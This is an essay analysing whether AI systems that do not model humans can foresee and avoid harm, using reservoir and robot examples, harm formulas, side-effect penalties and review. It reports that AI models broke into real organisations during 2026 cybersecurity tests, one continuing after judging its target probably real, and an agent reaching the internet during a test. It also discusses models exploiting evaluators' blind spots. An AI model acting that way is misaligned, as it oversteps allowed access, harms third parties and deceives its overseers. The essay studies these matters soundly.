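| Harmful treatment of a susceptible few | A cue that separates them from other users | Weakens it, since a crude cue may be enough |
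| Persuasion by quantity | Many plausible claims about the subject | Probably weakens it a little |
| Results that exploit what evaluators cannot see | Feedback from them, or a test with the same gaps | Leaves it untouched |
| Flaws that survive repeated redesign | Reviewers who reject only the flaws they notice | Leaves it untouched |

The first two rows hold only while the system knows nothing about people, and feedback from evaluators can leak information about them. The system may therefore start to plan tricks that were previously only selected. In Wen and colleagues' study, the model's programs passed tests that the students wrote afterwards and that the model had never seen in training. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to predict which tests people would write, which would amount to a small model of humans.

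## Can a system foresee harm to people it does not model?

A system that knows nothing about people has no way to tell when it is about to hurt them. This is the main objection to human-blind systems, and it rests on a simple fact about decisions. Write w for the state of the world, o(w) for everything the system represents about that state, and π for its policy, the rule that turns what it represents into an action. If the system represents two states in the same way, so that o(w₁) = o(w₂), then

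π(o(w₁)) = π(o(w₂)),

and it acts in the same way in both. Suppose the only difference is that someone is standing in the way in w₁ and nobody is in w₂. A system that does not represent this difference cannot be careful in w₁ and bold in w₂. It must be either careless in both or cautious in both.

### A reservoir with people below it

An example with invented numbers shows what a system can lose by not modelling people. A controller decides each day whether to release water from a reservoir to generate electricity. Each release is worth 10, but on 5 per cent of days there are people in the valley below, and a release then also does harm worth 500. If the controller always releases, it averages 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15 a day. If it never releases, it averages 0. Releasing at random on a share q of days averages −15q, which is no better than never releasing. A controller that released only when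 the valley was empty would average 0.95 × 10 = 9.5.

| Policy | What the controller must represent | Daily average |
|---|---|---|
| Always release | Nothing about the valley | −15 |
| Never release | Nothing about the valley | 0 |
| Release on weekdays, if people visit only at weekends | The day of the week | 7.1 |
| Release when the valley is empty | Whether anyone is there | 9.5 |

The blind controller is safe here only because people visit fairly often. If they are in the valley on a share p of days, releasing every day averages 10 − 500p, which is positive whenever p is below 2 per cent. If people visit on 1 per cent of days, the blind controller does best by releasing every day, which averages 5 and floods the valley with people in it three or four times a year. A controller that could detect people would average 9.9 and hurt nobody. A system that cannot detect people can therefore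 be dangerous as well as useless, even if its objective counts the harm in full.

The weekday policy qualifies the objection. A controller can avoid people without representing them if it represents something correlated with their presence, such as the day of the week. Its designers could also write in a rule against weekend releases, much like the rule against building over a cemetery. But if the pattern changes, for example when a school visits the valley on a Tuesday, the controller cannot detect that the rule has stopped working.

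A heat camera that detects warm bodies recovers the full 9.5 without any psychology. This is body-level knowledge, which STEM AI excludes but the behaviourist genie could have. The camera doesn't need to be perfect. If it misses people on a share m of the days when they are there, and raises a false alarm on a share f of the others, the average is

9.5(1 − f) − 24.5m.

With 5 per cent false alarms and 2 per cent misses, this is still about 8.5.

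Suppose there are people in the valley and the controller can sound a siren before it releases the water. If c is the chance that everyone leaves in time, the release is worth 10 − 500(1 − c), which is positive only if c is above 98 per cent. To estimate c, the controller has to predict whether the campers will wake up, and whether they will believe the siren or ignore it because of last month's false alarms. A system that can make these predictions has a human model, even if nobody calls it that.

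The camera can often make this prediction unnecessary. The controller can sound the siren, look again, and release the water only once the valley is empty. This works as long as waiting does little harm. If the dam will overflow in twenty minutes and the valley takes an hour to clear, the controller has to choose between bad options before the camera shows how people react.

### Harm as a comparison

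A camera shows who is in the valley but not whether a release would leave them worse off. If a storm is about to flood the valley anyway, a smaller release now might do them no extra harm, or even save them by reducing the pressure on the dam. To judge this, the controller has to compare what would happen with and without the release.

On the most widely accepted philosophical definition, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. Suppose a system takes action a in circumstances x, and the outcome is y. Let ā be a default action, such as doing nothing, and let y* be an outcome that the default might have produced. If U measures how good a result is for the person, the harm is

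h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over the possible y*. The probability is the chance that the default would have led to y*, given what actually happened. The maximum makes the formula count only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default, so a benefit in one case cannot cancel a harm in another.

Richens and his colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A risky treatment cures 80 per cent and kills the rest.

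| Share of all patients | Mild treatment | Risky treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80% | 80% |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0% | 10% |

The two treatments save the same number of people, so a system that counts only survivors rates them equally. Doctors prefer the mild one because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it. Recovery rates don't show this difference, so a system needs a causal model of how the disease and the treatment work to find it.

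Standard machine-learning methods use what Richens and colleagues call factual objectives, which score only the action, the circumstances and the outcome. Their main result is a proof that for any factual objective, under mild conditions, the link between actions and outcomes could change so that the objective favours needlessly harmful actions. An action is needlessly harmful if another would serve the person at least as well and do less expected harm. Retraining the system after the change does not fix the problem. An objective that subtracts a penalty for harm, U − λh with λ above zero, never favours needlessly harmful actions.

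Ordinary caution is not enough, as an investment example shows. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, though it could easily be much higher or lower. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. An assistant that penalises variable returns never makes that trade, however large the penalty, and if the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment. Its objective does not distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. An assistant that instead penalises harm never reduces Alice's expected return.

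The penalty can also make a practical difference. Richens and colleagues applied it to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, built from the results of randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average benefit was 19.3 milligrams a day, but a heavy penalty on harm (λ = 100) lowered the best dose to 17.3. A dose with 2 per cent less benefit could avoid 90 per cent of the expected harm.

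The formula supports the objection because it refers to a person, and a system with no representation of her has nothing to put in for U or for what would have happened to her. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an AI expects from a decision in terms of the AI's own internal model of the world, which may be wrong. If the reservoir controller's model contains no people, the harm it expects from a release is always zero, even on days when a release would drown someone.

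But the theorem concerns causes and doesn't depend on modelling minds. U is survival in the disease example and a reduction in symptoms in the drug example. A system could do both calculations from medical data without predicting anything a patient thinks or chooses. The result also counts against systems that do model people. Richens and colleagues describe a health assistant that learns from feedback from Alice and her doctors, which penalises harmful treatments. The assistant appears safe, but its objective is still factual, so by the theorem some change in conditions would make its best policy harmful. The theorem does not show that such a change is likely.

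Philosophers also disagree about how to define harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) describes rival accounts on which an event harms someone if it causes a state that is bad for her. One version adds that a state is bad for her if she would have been better off without it. This dispute doesn't help the human-blind system, since all these accounts refer to how things go for a particular person.

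### Harm that passes through beliefs

Some harms depend on what a person believes. Suppose the transport planner reverses the direction of the trams on a one-way street. The trams are no faster or heavier than before, and people cross at the same places. But residents have looked left before crossing for thirty years, and the trams now come from the right. A system with excellent body-level knowledge could calculate the force of a collision, but it would have no representation of people looking the wrong way. It could not foresee the first accidents, though it could learn from them that the street had become dangerous.

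Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, call this kind of harm an epistemic side effect, a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that a system causes but that is not part of its objective. The change may leave a person with a false belief or make her lose track of something she knew. Gaining a true belief can also cause harm. In one of their examples, Bob wrongly thinks a shopping mall is closed during a pandemic. His virtual assistant tells him it is open, so he goes there and catches the disease.

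The team tested the idea in a small simulated kitchen. A robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a simulated human comes in to do a task of her own. She has not seen what the robot did and cannot see inside closed cupboards. Every action costs her one point, with extra penalties for injury or illness. The researchers compared a robot that considered only its own task with two that also received a reward for leaving the kitchen in a good state for her. One of these assumed that she could see everything. The other allowed for what she had actually seen. It received a final bonus proportional to

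E[V(h, s)],

where s is the state of the kitchen, h is everything the human has observed, and V is how well she can expect to do from there. The formula needs h because the human acts on what she has observed, not on the true state of the kitchen.

| Situation | Considers only its task | Assumes she sees everything | Allows for what she has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| She needs the dishes | −7 | 0 | 0 |
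| She needs the utensils | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| She needs the dishes and checks only one cupboard | She never finishes | 0 | 0 |
| A sign warns of a wet floor | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| An open cupboard would reveal expired food | −8 | −8 | 0 |

The numbers are the human's extra losses. The robot that planned only for its own task put all the dishes and utensils in whichever cupboard was quickest to reach. The robot that assumed she could see everything put them in the cupboard most convenient for her, though she didn't know to look there for the utensils. Only the third robot returned everything to where she expected it, and it lost four points by doing so.

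The wet floor is the most revealing case, because the robot that assumed she could see everything hurt her even though it had a model of what she wanted and her losses reduced its reward. It did not represent the possibility that she was unaware of the water, so it treated the warning sign as making no difference and knocked it over.

A much simpler robot, with no human model, would also have done well if it had followed a rule to leave everything as it found it. It would have put back the dishes and utensils, walked round the sign and closed the cupboard. So the experiment does not prove that a robot needs to represent beliefs to protect them. But the simple rule is not enough when the task itself requires a change. A robot that uses the last of the milk can't put it back, and whether it should leave a note depends on whether somebody is counting on finding milk in the morning.

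Klassen and his co-authors wrote the human's possible behaviours by hand, which would be impossible outside a toy kitchen. In an earlier workshop version, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, they suggest that the robot could simulate the human instead. It would sample goals she might have, work out how someone with each goal would act, and estimate how well she would do, which requires quite a rich human model. They also admit that their method discourages false beliefs only when these beliefs lower the human's reward. To penalise false beliefs themselves, the robot would need an explicit model of what she believes.

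### How people respond and what they come to want

A system can also cause harm through how society reacts to it. Suppose the reservoir controller with a camera works so well that people come to think of the valley as safe. Someone opens a campsite, and people are now in the valley on 60 per cent of days. The controller still hurts nobody, but its average falls from 9.5 to 4. The camera would reveal the change once it had happened, but that would not help a system choosing where to build the dam, because a dam is hard to move after people have started using the valley.

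Shah raised a larger version of this problem in 2019, in reply to Kumar and Garrabrant. Some researchers hope that the builders of the first very powerful AI system could use it to stop anyone from creating a dangerous one. A human-blind system would have to help without considering how society would respond to any step of the plan. Shah thought this would probably limit the builders to plans that people had devised themselves, with the system supplying a particular capability, such as a new technology. He found it particularly hard to imagine this approach succeeding, but said he had only intuition to support that view.

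Shah argued more generally that people want very few of the things a capable system could do, and that picking these out takes many bits of information, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. Picking one plan out of a million takes about 20 bits. An instruction to prefer plans with small effects provides a few of the bits needed, but most of the rest describe what people want, and a system with that information can model people. Shah also worried that a restriction on large effects strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would produce a system that never did anything, like the reservoir controller that never releases water.

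His argument is strongest when the system has to choose among plans on its own. People can also supply the missing bits by narrowing the task beforehand, as when they ask for the shape of one protein. They must then think through the social consequences themselves, and they may do it badly, but they would at least know that the system had not done it.

What people want can also change. In 2018 Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, warned that even AI systems trying to help could unintentionally corrupt human values. He compared human values to a machine-learning system that works well on familiar inputs but fails on strange ones, as when tiny changes to a photograph make an image classifier misidentify an object. Dai suspected that people's values make sense only in a fairly small range of situations. An AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral thinking could not keep up,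 or invent pleasures that part of them could not resist. If people asked for help with moral questions, it might find arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

One researcher thought the comparison was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and notice when their intuitions have stopped making sense. Dai agreed that this offers some protection but said that reasoning and intuition can go wrong together. He gave Nazism and cults as possible examples of people exploiting this weakness in others. Another participant asked what it could mean for someone's values to be wrong, since there may be nothing else to measure them against. Dai had no formal answer, but his intuition was that a person's reactions become close to random in unfamiliar situations, and that it would be a mistake to treat random reactions as what the person really wants.

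A human-blind system could not notice that it was causing this kind of damage. Suppose it designs a painkiller and a factory that makes it for almost nothing. It might represent how the molecule binds to a receptor in the brain but not that people would start to want the drug more than anything else. Dai's worry about speed applies especially to such systems, because they would accelerate technology without helping people understand how to handle it. Kumar and Garrabrant concede something similar when they write that access to a superintelligent system that does not encode people's values would not obviously lead to a future in which those values are realised. They connect this difficulty to Dai's work.

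A system's ignorance of people also offers some protection. The human-blind chemist might produce an addictive drug by accident, but it could not search for the most addictive one, because it could not predict craving. Likewise, the persuasive but false moral arguments Dai describes are a danger mainly from systems that know a lot about people. The protection fails if people keep rewarding whatever they find hardest to resist, as with the flattering messages in the bridge example.

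### Knowledge without care

Knowing about people does not necessarily make a system careful. Language models contain a great deal of information about people, companies and what it means to damage them, yet in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests.

In OpenAI's case, an agent found its own way onto the internet during a test. Anthropic's incidents began with a human mistake, according to Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026). Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access and were attacking simulated targets, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected. The company found break-ins at three organisations when it reviewed 141,006 test sessions. *Anthropic says Claude models breached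 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the break-ins involved six sessions and three models.

Much of this resembles a faulty camera that shows an empty valley, because the models had false information about whether real people would bear the consequences. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That description fits one of the models less well. Hamit reports Anthropic's account that this model eventually recognised that its target was probably real and continued anyway, in some sessions reasoning that the company must still be part of the exercise.

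Another model stopped when it concluded that it had reached a real system unconnected to the exercise. This supports the objection, because a system with no representation of real organisations and the people who depend on them could not have stopped for that reason, although a list of permitted targets might have stopped it for a different one. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic about this behaviour but, Reuters reports, wanted more testing before drawing a firm conclusion. The models faced similar situations with broadly similar knowledge, so the difference in their behaviour probably has to do with how training led them to use that knowledge.

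If the reservoir controller's objective counts only the electricity, it releases water every day, whether or not it has a camera. If the objective does count the harm but a bug reverses the objective's sign, as happened to the reward in OpenAI's GPT-2 project, a controller with a camera will release water only when there are people in the valley.

| Controller's objective | Daily average without a camera | Daily average with a camera |
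|---|---|---|
| Counts electricity and harm | 0 | 9.5 |
| Counts only electricity | −15 | −15 |
| Counts both, with the sign reversed | −15 | −24.5 |

The camera makes the best result better and the worst result worse, and it makes no difference to a controller whose objective ignores people. The objection is therefore right that a system must know something about people, or about something that reliably accompanies them, before it can adjust its behaviour to protect them. But that is no reason to expect a system with this knowledge to use it well. Someone who trusts the objective would see the middle column as a waste of the reservoir, while someone who doesn't might think it worth giving up 9.5 to avoid −24.5.

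The knowledge does not have to be inside the system, either. If an operator checks the valley each morning and unlocks the controls only when no one is there, a controller with no information about people can earn the full 9.5. The operator must be able to see the valley and know that a release is dangerous, both of which are easy with a reservoir. But if a human-blind system proposes a new material or a new kind of reactor, the people who approve it may not know where to look for people at risk.

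## What can take the place of a model of humans in preventing harm?

If a system cannot predict what people think or want, its designers have to protect people in some other way. They can penalise it for changing the world more than its task requires, or give it rules about human bodies. They can leave it some knowledge of people but train it so that it gains nothing by influencing them. They can also have people check every plan before anyone carries it out.

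### Penalties for side effects

Suppose a robot has to cross a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest route. If its objective mentions only speed, it breaks the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to discourage this without listing everything the robot must leave alone. (Kumar was one of the co-authors.) At each step, their system receives

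r − β d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world, and s′ is a baseline, meaning the state the world would be in by default. The penalty d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets how much the penalty matters. With a suitable β, the system will break eggs to make an omelette, which earns a large reward, but not a vase that saves it a few steps.

Several versions of the penalty fit one formula:

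d(s; s′) = Σ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)).

Each x is something the system might do later, Vₓ(s) is how well it could do it starting from s, wₓ is the weight given to x, and f turns the difference into a penalty. In relative reachability, x covers every possible state of the world, V is how easily the system could reach that state, and f counts only losses. In attainable utility preservation, a method from Alexander Turner and colleagues, x covers a set of arbitrary goals, and f penalises gains in ability as well as losses. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) rewarded a system for staying able to do whatever somebody might ask of it next, such as putting flowers in the vase. Where nothing happens by chance, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

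Penalising an AI system for gaining abilities can protect people even if the system has no information about them. A theorem-proving system that took over a hospital's computers would become able to do many new things, so it would probably receive a large penalty even if it had no model of any patient. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that an action with large effects on many arbitrary goals is likely to have large effects on the true objective too.

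The choice of baseline matters a great deal, and each obvious choice can encourage bad behaviour.

| Baseline | Behaviour it can encourage |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | Taking a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it |
| The world if the system had never acted | Earning a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then putting it back so that it breaks after all |
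| The world if the system had skipped only its latest action | Opening the front door and leaving it open, so that the wind knocks over a vase |

Krakovna and colleagues preferred the last baseline in 2018 but recommended the middle one in their 2020 paper. Neither baseline counts harm that would have happened anyway. This stops the system from taking people's lunch, but it also means the system is not penalized for letting someone drown.

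The tests so far used very small simulated worlds. When a computer could calculate the 2020 version of the penalty exactly, the system avoided all the side effects the team tested for and left the sushi alone. On the hardest puzzle, the exact calculation ran out of memory. With an approximation, the system still caused an average of 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 without a penalty.

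A more basic problem for a human-blind system is that the penalty covers only changes in what the system represents. Suppose a room contains two vases and a person. The system can break either vase or kill the person, in any combination, and nobody can undo any of these actions. If every state has equal weight and time does not matter, the relative reachability penalty is the share of states that the system has made unreachable.

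| What the system does | Penalty if it represents only the vases | Penalty if it also represents the person |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks one vase | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Breaks both vases | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Kills the person | 0 | 0.50 |
| Breaks one vase and kills the person | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A system that does not represent the person receives no penalty for killing her. Even if it does represent her, the penalty is only as large as the one for breaking a single vase, so it would kill her rather than break both vases.

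People may still get some protection by accident, when whatever hurts them also changes something the system represents. For example, if the reservoir controller represents the riverbanks, it is penalized for a flood that washes the banks away. But the penalty is the same whether or not anyone is camping there.

Designers could increase the weights wₓ for states in which the person is alive. That would build in a judgement about what matters, and Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* (2019) that no such measure can work without one. He imagined an AI with four possible outputs, three that turn on coloured lights and one that starts a nuclear war. The war is obviously the larger effect by standards like ours, but under a goal that made a yellow light unimaginably bad, it might be the low-impact choice. Armstrong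 also pointed out that every action changes something irreversibly, including the air currents in a room, so somebody has to decide that the vase matters and the currents don't. Arbital's *Low impact* likewise treats the choice of which variables to protect as a complicated question of values.

Armstrong thought this choice was strictly easier than specifying human values in full, because people with very different politics and morals would agree about the vase and the air currents. But his own failed attempts made him suspect that it was much harder than the rest of the problem. One reader objected that he was considering every conceivable goal, when a capable system would probably divide up the world in a way that made the yellow-light goal look unreasonable. That is a fair reply about vases, but it is less reassuring about people if the designers have deliberately kept the system from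 forming a concept of what a person is.

Shah's argument about bits of information leads to the same conclusion, because a preference for small effects supplies only a few of the bits needed. He was more hopeful about methods like the one that inferred Alice's wishes from her unbroken vase. They supply more bits and can distinguish a good large effect from a bad one. But they do this by modelling what people want, so a human-blind system cannot use them. Its designers can use their own knowledge of people to set the weights, but only for harms they think of in advance.

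### Rules about bodies

Factories already protect people from machines that have no model of human minds. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for the companies that install the robots. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reports that the revision added the safety requirements from ISO/TS 15066, a previously separate document on collaborative applications, where people and robots share a workspace.

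One kind of protection keeps people and moving robots apart. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* mentions fences, safety scanners, light curtains and the robot's own safety functions as alternatives. A light curtain is a set of beams across an opening, and the machine stops when something interrupts a beam. It works the same way for careless and careful workers because it detects only that something is there.

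Another kind of safeguard limits how much harm a robot can do. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists a maximum-force test for "Class I" robots among the changes to Part 1. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, these robots are very weak, pose no significant hazard, and face less demanding control requirements than other robots. If a robot is too weak to injure anyone, it matters much less whether it can detect people.

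A stronger robot can slow down or stop as people approach, an approach that engineers call speed and separation monitoring. A simplified version of the rule requires the distance between them to be at least

D = v_p(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + m.

Here v_p is the speed at which a person might walk towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is the time it takes to react, t_s is the time it then takes to stop, b is the distance it travels while braking, and m is a margin for measurement errors. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes to a stop in 0.4 seconds. The robot travels 0.2 metres while braking, so with a margin of 0.1 metres, D is 1.2 metres. At half the speed, with the same brakes, D falls to about 0.7 metres.

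A worst-case assumption can take the place of a model of humans. A robot can be designed to stay safe even if a person walks straight at it at any moment, so it doesn't have to predict where she will go. This is practical because the robot can stop in half a second, during which she covers only 0.8 metres. A worst-case rule forbids more when the delay between an action and its effect is longer. If water released from a reservoir takes ten minutes to reach the valley and nobody can call it back, a person could walk 960 metres in that time. Under the rule, the reservoir controller could release water only if nobody was within almost a kilometre of the flood's path, and a camera pointed at the valley floor is not enough to check that.

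The same approach can prevent some accidents that result from false beliefs. If a tram can always stop in time for someone who steps off the kerb, it will not hit residents who look the wrong way, even though it has no model of what they believe. But on a narrow street, it would have to move very slowly to be able to stop in time.

Exposure limits protect people from chemicals, radiation and noise in much the same way. A system can keep a solvent's concentration below a fixed limit without representing what the solvent does to the lungs. But someone has to determine that limit first, and if a chemistry system with no model of humans invents a new molecule, there is no limit for it until toxicologists have studied it. Existing rules also have gaps. ISO (2025) acknowledges that noise from a robot installation can be a significant hazard but does not cover it in Part 2.

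These rules work partly because a factory is a controlled place. An employer can train workers and decide who enters a robot's work area, but a shop cannot do the same with customers and their children. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), Part 1 does not apply to consumer products, medical robots, or service robots in places open to the public. Part 2 also emphasises risk assessment, as The Robot Report notes, so people have to consider how workers might get hurt before the robot starts. The robot can work without a model of humans because the people who designed its workplace used their own understanding of how humans behave.

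Rules for protecting people's bodies do little to prevent harms that do not depend on contact or dose. An addictive painkiller might pass every test for poison, and a rule about keeping a safe distance from it would not stop people from craving it.

### Removing the incentive to influence people

Some systems cannot work without information about people. A service that recommends articles, for example, has to predict what its users will like. If it earns a reward for every click, it may also have an incentive to make their tastes more predictable. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed a way to remove this incentive without removing the system's knowledge of its users.

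A part of the world is called "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. The designers of a recommender might not want it to steer users toward any particular set of beliefs, even one they approve of.

The method starts from a causal diagram with four points: the system's action A, the delicate part of the world Z, everything else S, and the reward R. Arrows run from A to S and Z, and from S and Z to R. A system can have an incentive to control anything on a path of arrows from its action to its reward. For the recommender, one such path runs from the article it shows (A), through the user's tastes (Z), to the click (R).

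Farquhar and his colleagues remove the arrows by which the action could affect Z, including any that go through S. Ordinary training looks for the action a that maximises U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is the state of Z that results from that action. Their path-specific objective instead maximises

U(a, Z_ā),

where Z_ā is the state that Z would have reached under some default action ā. The system still takes account of the user's tastes, but it gets no credit for changing them.

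In the simplest test, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent takes the long route because it evaluates its options as though the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does.

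The researchers then gave the agent a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step. Sometimes it pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately used the short route. They regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases, because the agent responds to a change it did not try to cause. But its objective gives no weight to the fact that someone is in the river.

An agent can also regularly disturb a delicate state without aiming to. Its calculation leaves out the effect of its actions on people, but those actions still affect them. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated recommender that had ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed this drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate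 ones caused more because they repeatedly showed users the same topics.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", the researchers' term for a state in which accidental influence is unlikely to do much harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Stability is hard to prove, though one bad outcome can disprove it. They suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. But stability would fail, in another of their examples, if the articles that most interest a user happened to be the ones that would radicalise him.

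Another limit of the method is that it removes the incentive for useful warnings along with the incentive for manipulation. Suppose the reservoir's designers treat people's whereabouts as delicate, so that the controller has no incentive to frighten campers away with false alarms. If its objective counts only electricity, it will release the water while the campers are there. The method does not prevent this, because their deaths are not a means of producing electricity. If its objective also counts the harm, it will wait, but it will have no reason to sound a genuine siren. A siren helps only by getting people to leave, and the controller calculates as if they stay in the valley, where a release is worth 10 − 500 = −490.

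Somebody also has to estimate Z_ā. The most principled way is to simulate how people would change under a policy the designers trust, which may take a detailed human model. A cruder way is to record people's current preferences and assume they stay the same. The designers can sometimes do this calculation during training even if the system cannot observe the delicate state, so a nearly human-blind system could in principle use the method. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that psychological states such as beliefs are hard to observe. A system that cannot predict people also has little ability to manipulate them deliberately, so the method is more useful for recommenders than for a system like STEM AI.

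### People who check the plans

Human reviewers can use their own knowledge of people to judge a plan. A resident who sees a proposal to reverse the direction of the trams might point out that everyone on the street looks left before crossing. She only has to recognise this kind of harm when she sees the plan, whereas someone writing a rule or choosing a weight would have to foresee it before the system starts work.

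As *Thoughts on Human Models* argues, a reviewer's approval is also better evidence if the system has not learned what reviewers like. But an independent reviewer can still miss a dangerous flaw. If a plan contains one such flaw, and reviewers read a share c of the plan and recognise the flaw with probability k when they reach it, their chance of catching it is ck. The following figures are invented.

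| Kind of flaw | Reviewers read everything | Reviewers read a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (k = 0.9) | 90% | 23% |
| Unfamiliar (k = 0.1) | 10% | 2.5% |

A system that writes faster than people can read reduces c. Hiring more reviewers may raise c again, but it does little to raise k if they all lack the same knowledge. Time pressure can reduce both c and k, and may be one reason the students in Wen and colleagues' study accepted so many wrong programs.

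Reviewers recognise dangers partly by comparing a design with earlier ones and the accidents they caused. An engineer checking a suspension bridge can draw on a long record of failures, but an entirely new kind of reactor has no such record. A system without a model of humans is especially likely to produce unprecedented designs if it has learned from results alone and found its own way of reasoning. It is also badly placed to explain them, because a good explanation depends on what the reader already believes. The system's ignorance of people makes an engineer's approval more trustworthy, but it also makes her job harder, because the system cannot predict which step will confuse her or warn her about a danger to people that it does not represent.

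Some harms appear too late for a review to catch them. Chlorofluorocarbons came into use around 1930 as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants, and chemists did not warn until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. A careful reviewer in 1930 would probably have approved them. A longer trial helps with harms that show up within a few years, but it also delays any benefits of the invention. In an emergency, such as a dam about to overflow, there may be no time for a review.

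A system that learned from its reviewers might leave them less to check. Krakovna and colleagues considered it unclear how well a system can learn from human oversight to avoid side effects, and expected this to depend on how varied the situations were. They thought a built-in penalty for side effects would be more reliable, and suggested combining the two to reduce human input. For a human-blind system, another advantage is that fewer human judgements would reach its training.

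One way to combine them is to send people only the plans with large penalties. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts the strength of such a penalty while the system runs and comes with formal guarantees about how often violations occur. But such guarantees cover only what the designers have counted as a violation. A plan that would kill people whom the system does not represent may have a very small penalty and go ahead without anyone reading it.

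Reviewers could guard against this by also reading a random sample of the plans with small penalties. If they read 5 per cent of them and the system kept making the same fatal mistake, they would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an example by the time it had produced about 60 plans with that mistake. On average, though, 19 of those plans would have gone ahead before reviewers saw one.

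## Which tasks can be done safely without a model of humans, and are they enough?

Penalties, rules and reviewers each guard against only some of the harms that a human-blind system cannot foresee. They have less to do when the task itself hardly involves people. Call a task tolerant if a system can do it safely without a model of humans. Four tests help to pick out such tasks:

1. People can say what counts as success, and check for it, without referring to people. A computer or a measuring instrument can then judge the answers, so training never rewards the system for pleasing a reviewer.
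2. Nothing the system does reaches anybody until a person has examined it. That person may notice a danger that the system does not represent.
3. The output is not dangerous in use. Some harms start only after the examination, when somebody builds the thing or swallows it.
4. The task carries little information about people. Otherwise the system may form an implicit human model simply by getting better at its work.

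The table applies the tests to six tasks. The answers are rough judgements, and they assume a system trained for that task alone.

| Task | Checkable without reference to people | Examined before it reaches anyone | Safe in use | Little information about people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | Yes, if a computer can check the proof | Yes | Usually, but a proof might help to break codes | Yes, if a program generates the problems |
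| Protein structure | Yes, against laboratory measurements | Yes | Mostly, though others can build on it | Yes |
| Chip layout | Yes, by speed, heat and area | Yes, since manufacture is slow | Mostly | Yes |
| Weather forecasting | Yes, against the weather that follows | Only if a forecaster reads it first | Mostly, but a missed storm can kill | Mostly, though cities show up as warm patches |
| Drug design | In part, since only trials in people show whether a drug works | Yes, if a chemist decides what to make | No | In part |
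| Transit design | No | Yes | No | No |

Counting the tests a task passes does not show how safe it is overall, because each test covers a different kind of harm. Drug design does at least as well as transit design on every test, but someone misusing a drug-design system could do far more damage than a badly designed tramline would.

For some tasks, safety depends on how the output is used. A forecaster who reads a prediction of heavy rain can consider things the system does not represent, such as a festival on the flood plain. That check is lost if the forecast goes straight to a program that opens a dam's gates. A predicted protein shape is harmless by itself, but it is useful to people who design drugs. *AlphaFold accelerates artificial intelligence powered drug discovery* (Ren, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes using AI to find a molecule that inhibits a protein called CDK20. When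 one system's output feeds another, the tests have to cover both systems.

Even when a task passes all four tests, a system may still be safer without information about people, in case it gains access to the real world. One reader of Kumar and Garrabrant's post argued that systems which do not operate in the real world pose little risk, and that the main job is to make sure they don't. This is hard to guarantee, as OpenAI found when one of its agents got onto the internet during a test. A theorem prover that got out without any information about people would, at least at first, be less able to exploit them than one that had read most of what they have written.

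### What a proof checker can confirm

Theorem proving comes closest to passing every test because a computer can check each step of a proof written in a programming language such as Lean. The earlier formula, ga / (ga + (1 − g)b), gives the chance that a design is good once it has passed review, where b is the share of bad designs that pass. A sound proof checker makes b zero, so every proof that passes is valid, even if the system rarely produces one. The check also doesn't depend on a reviewer's taste.

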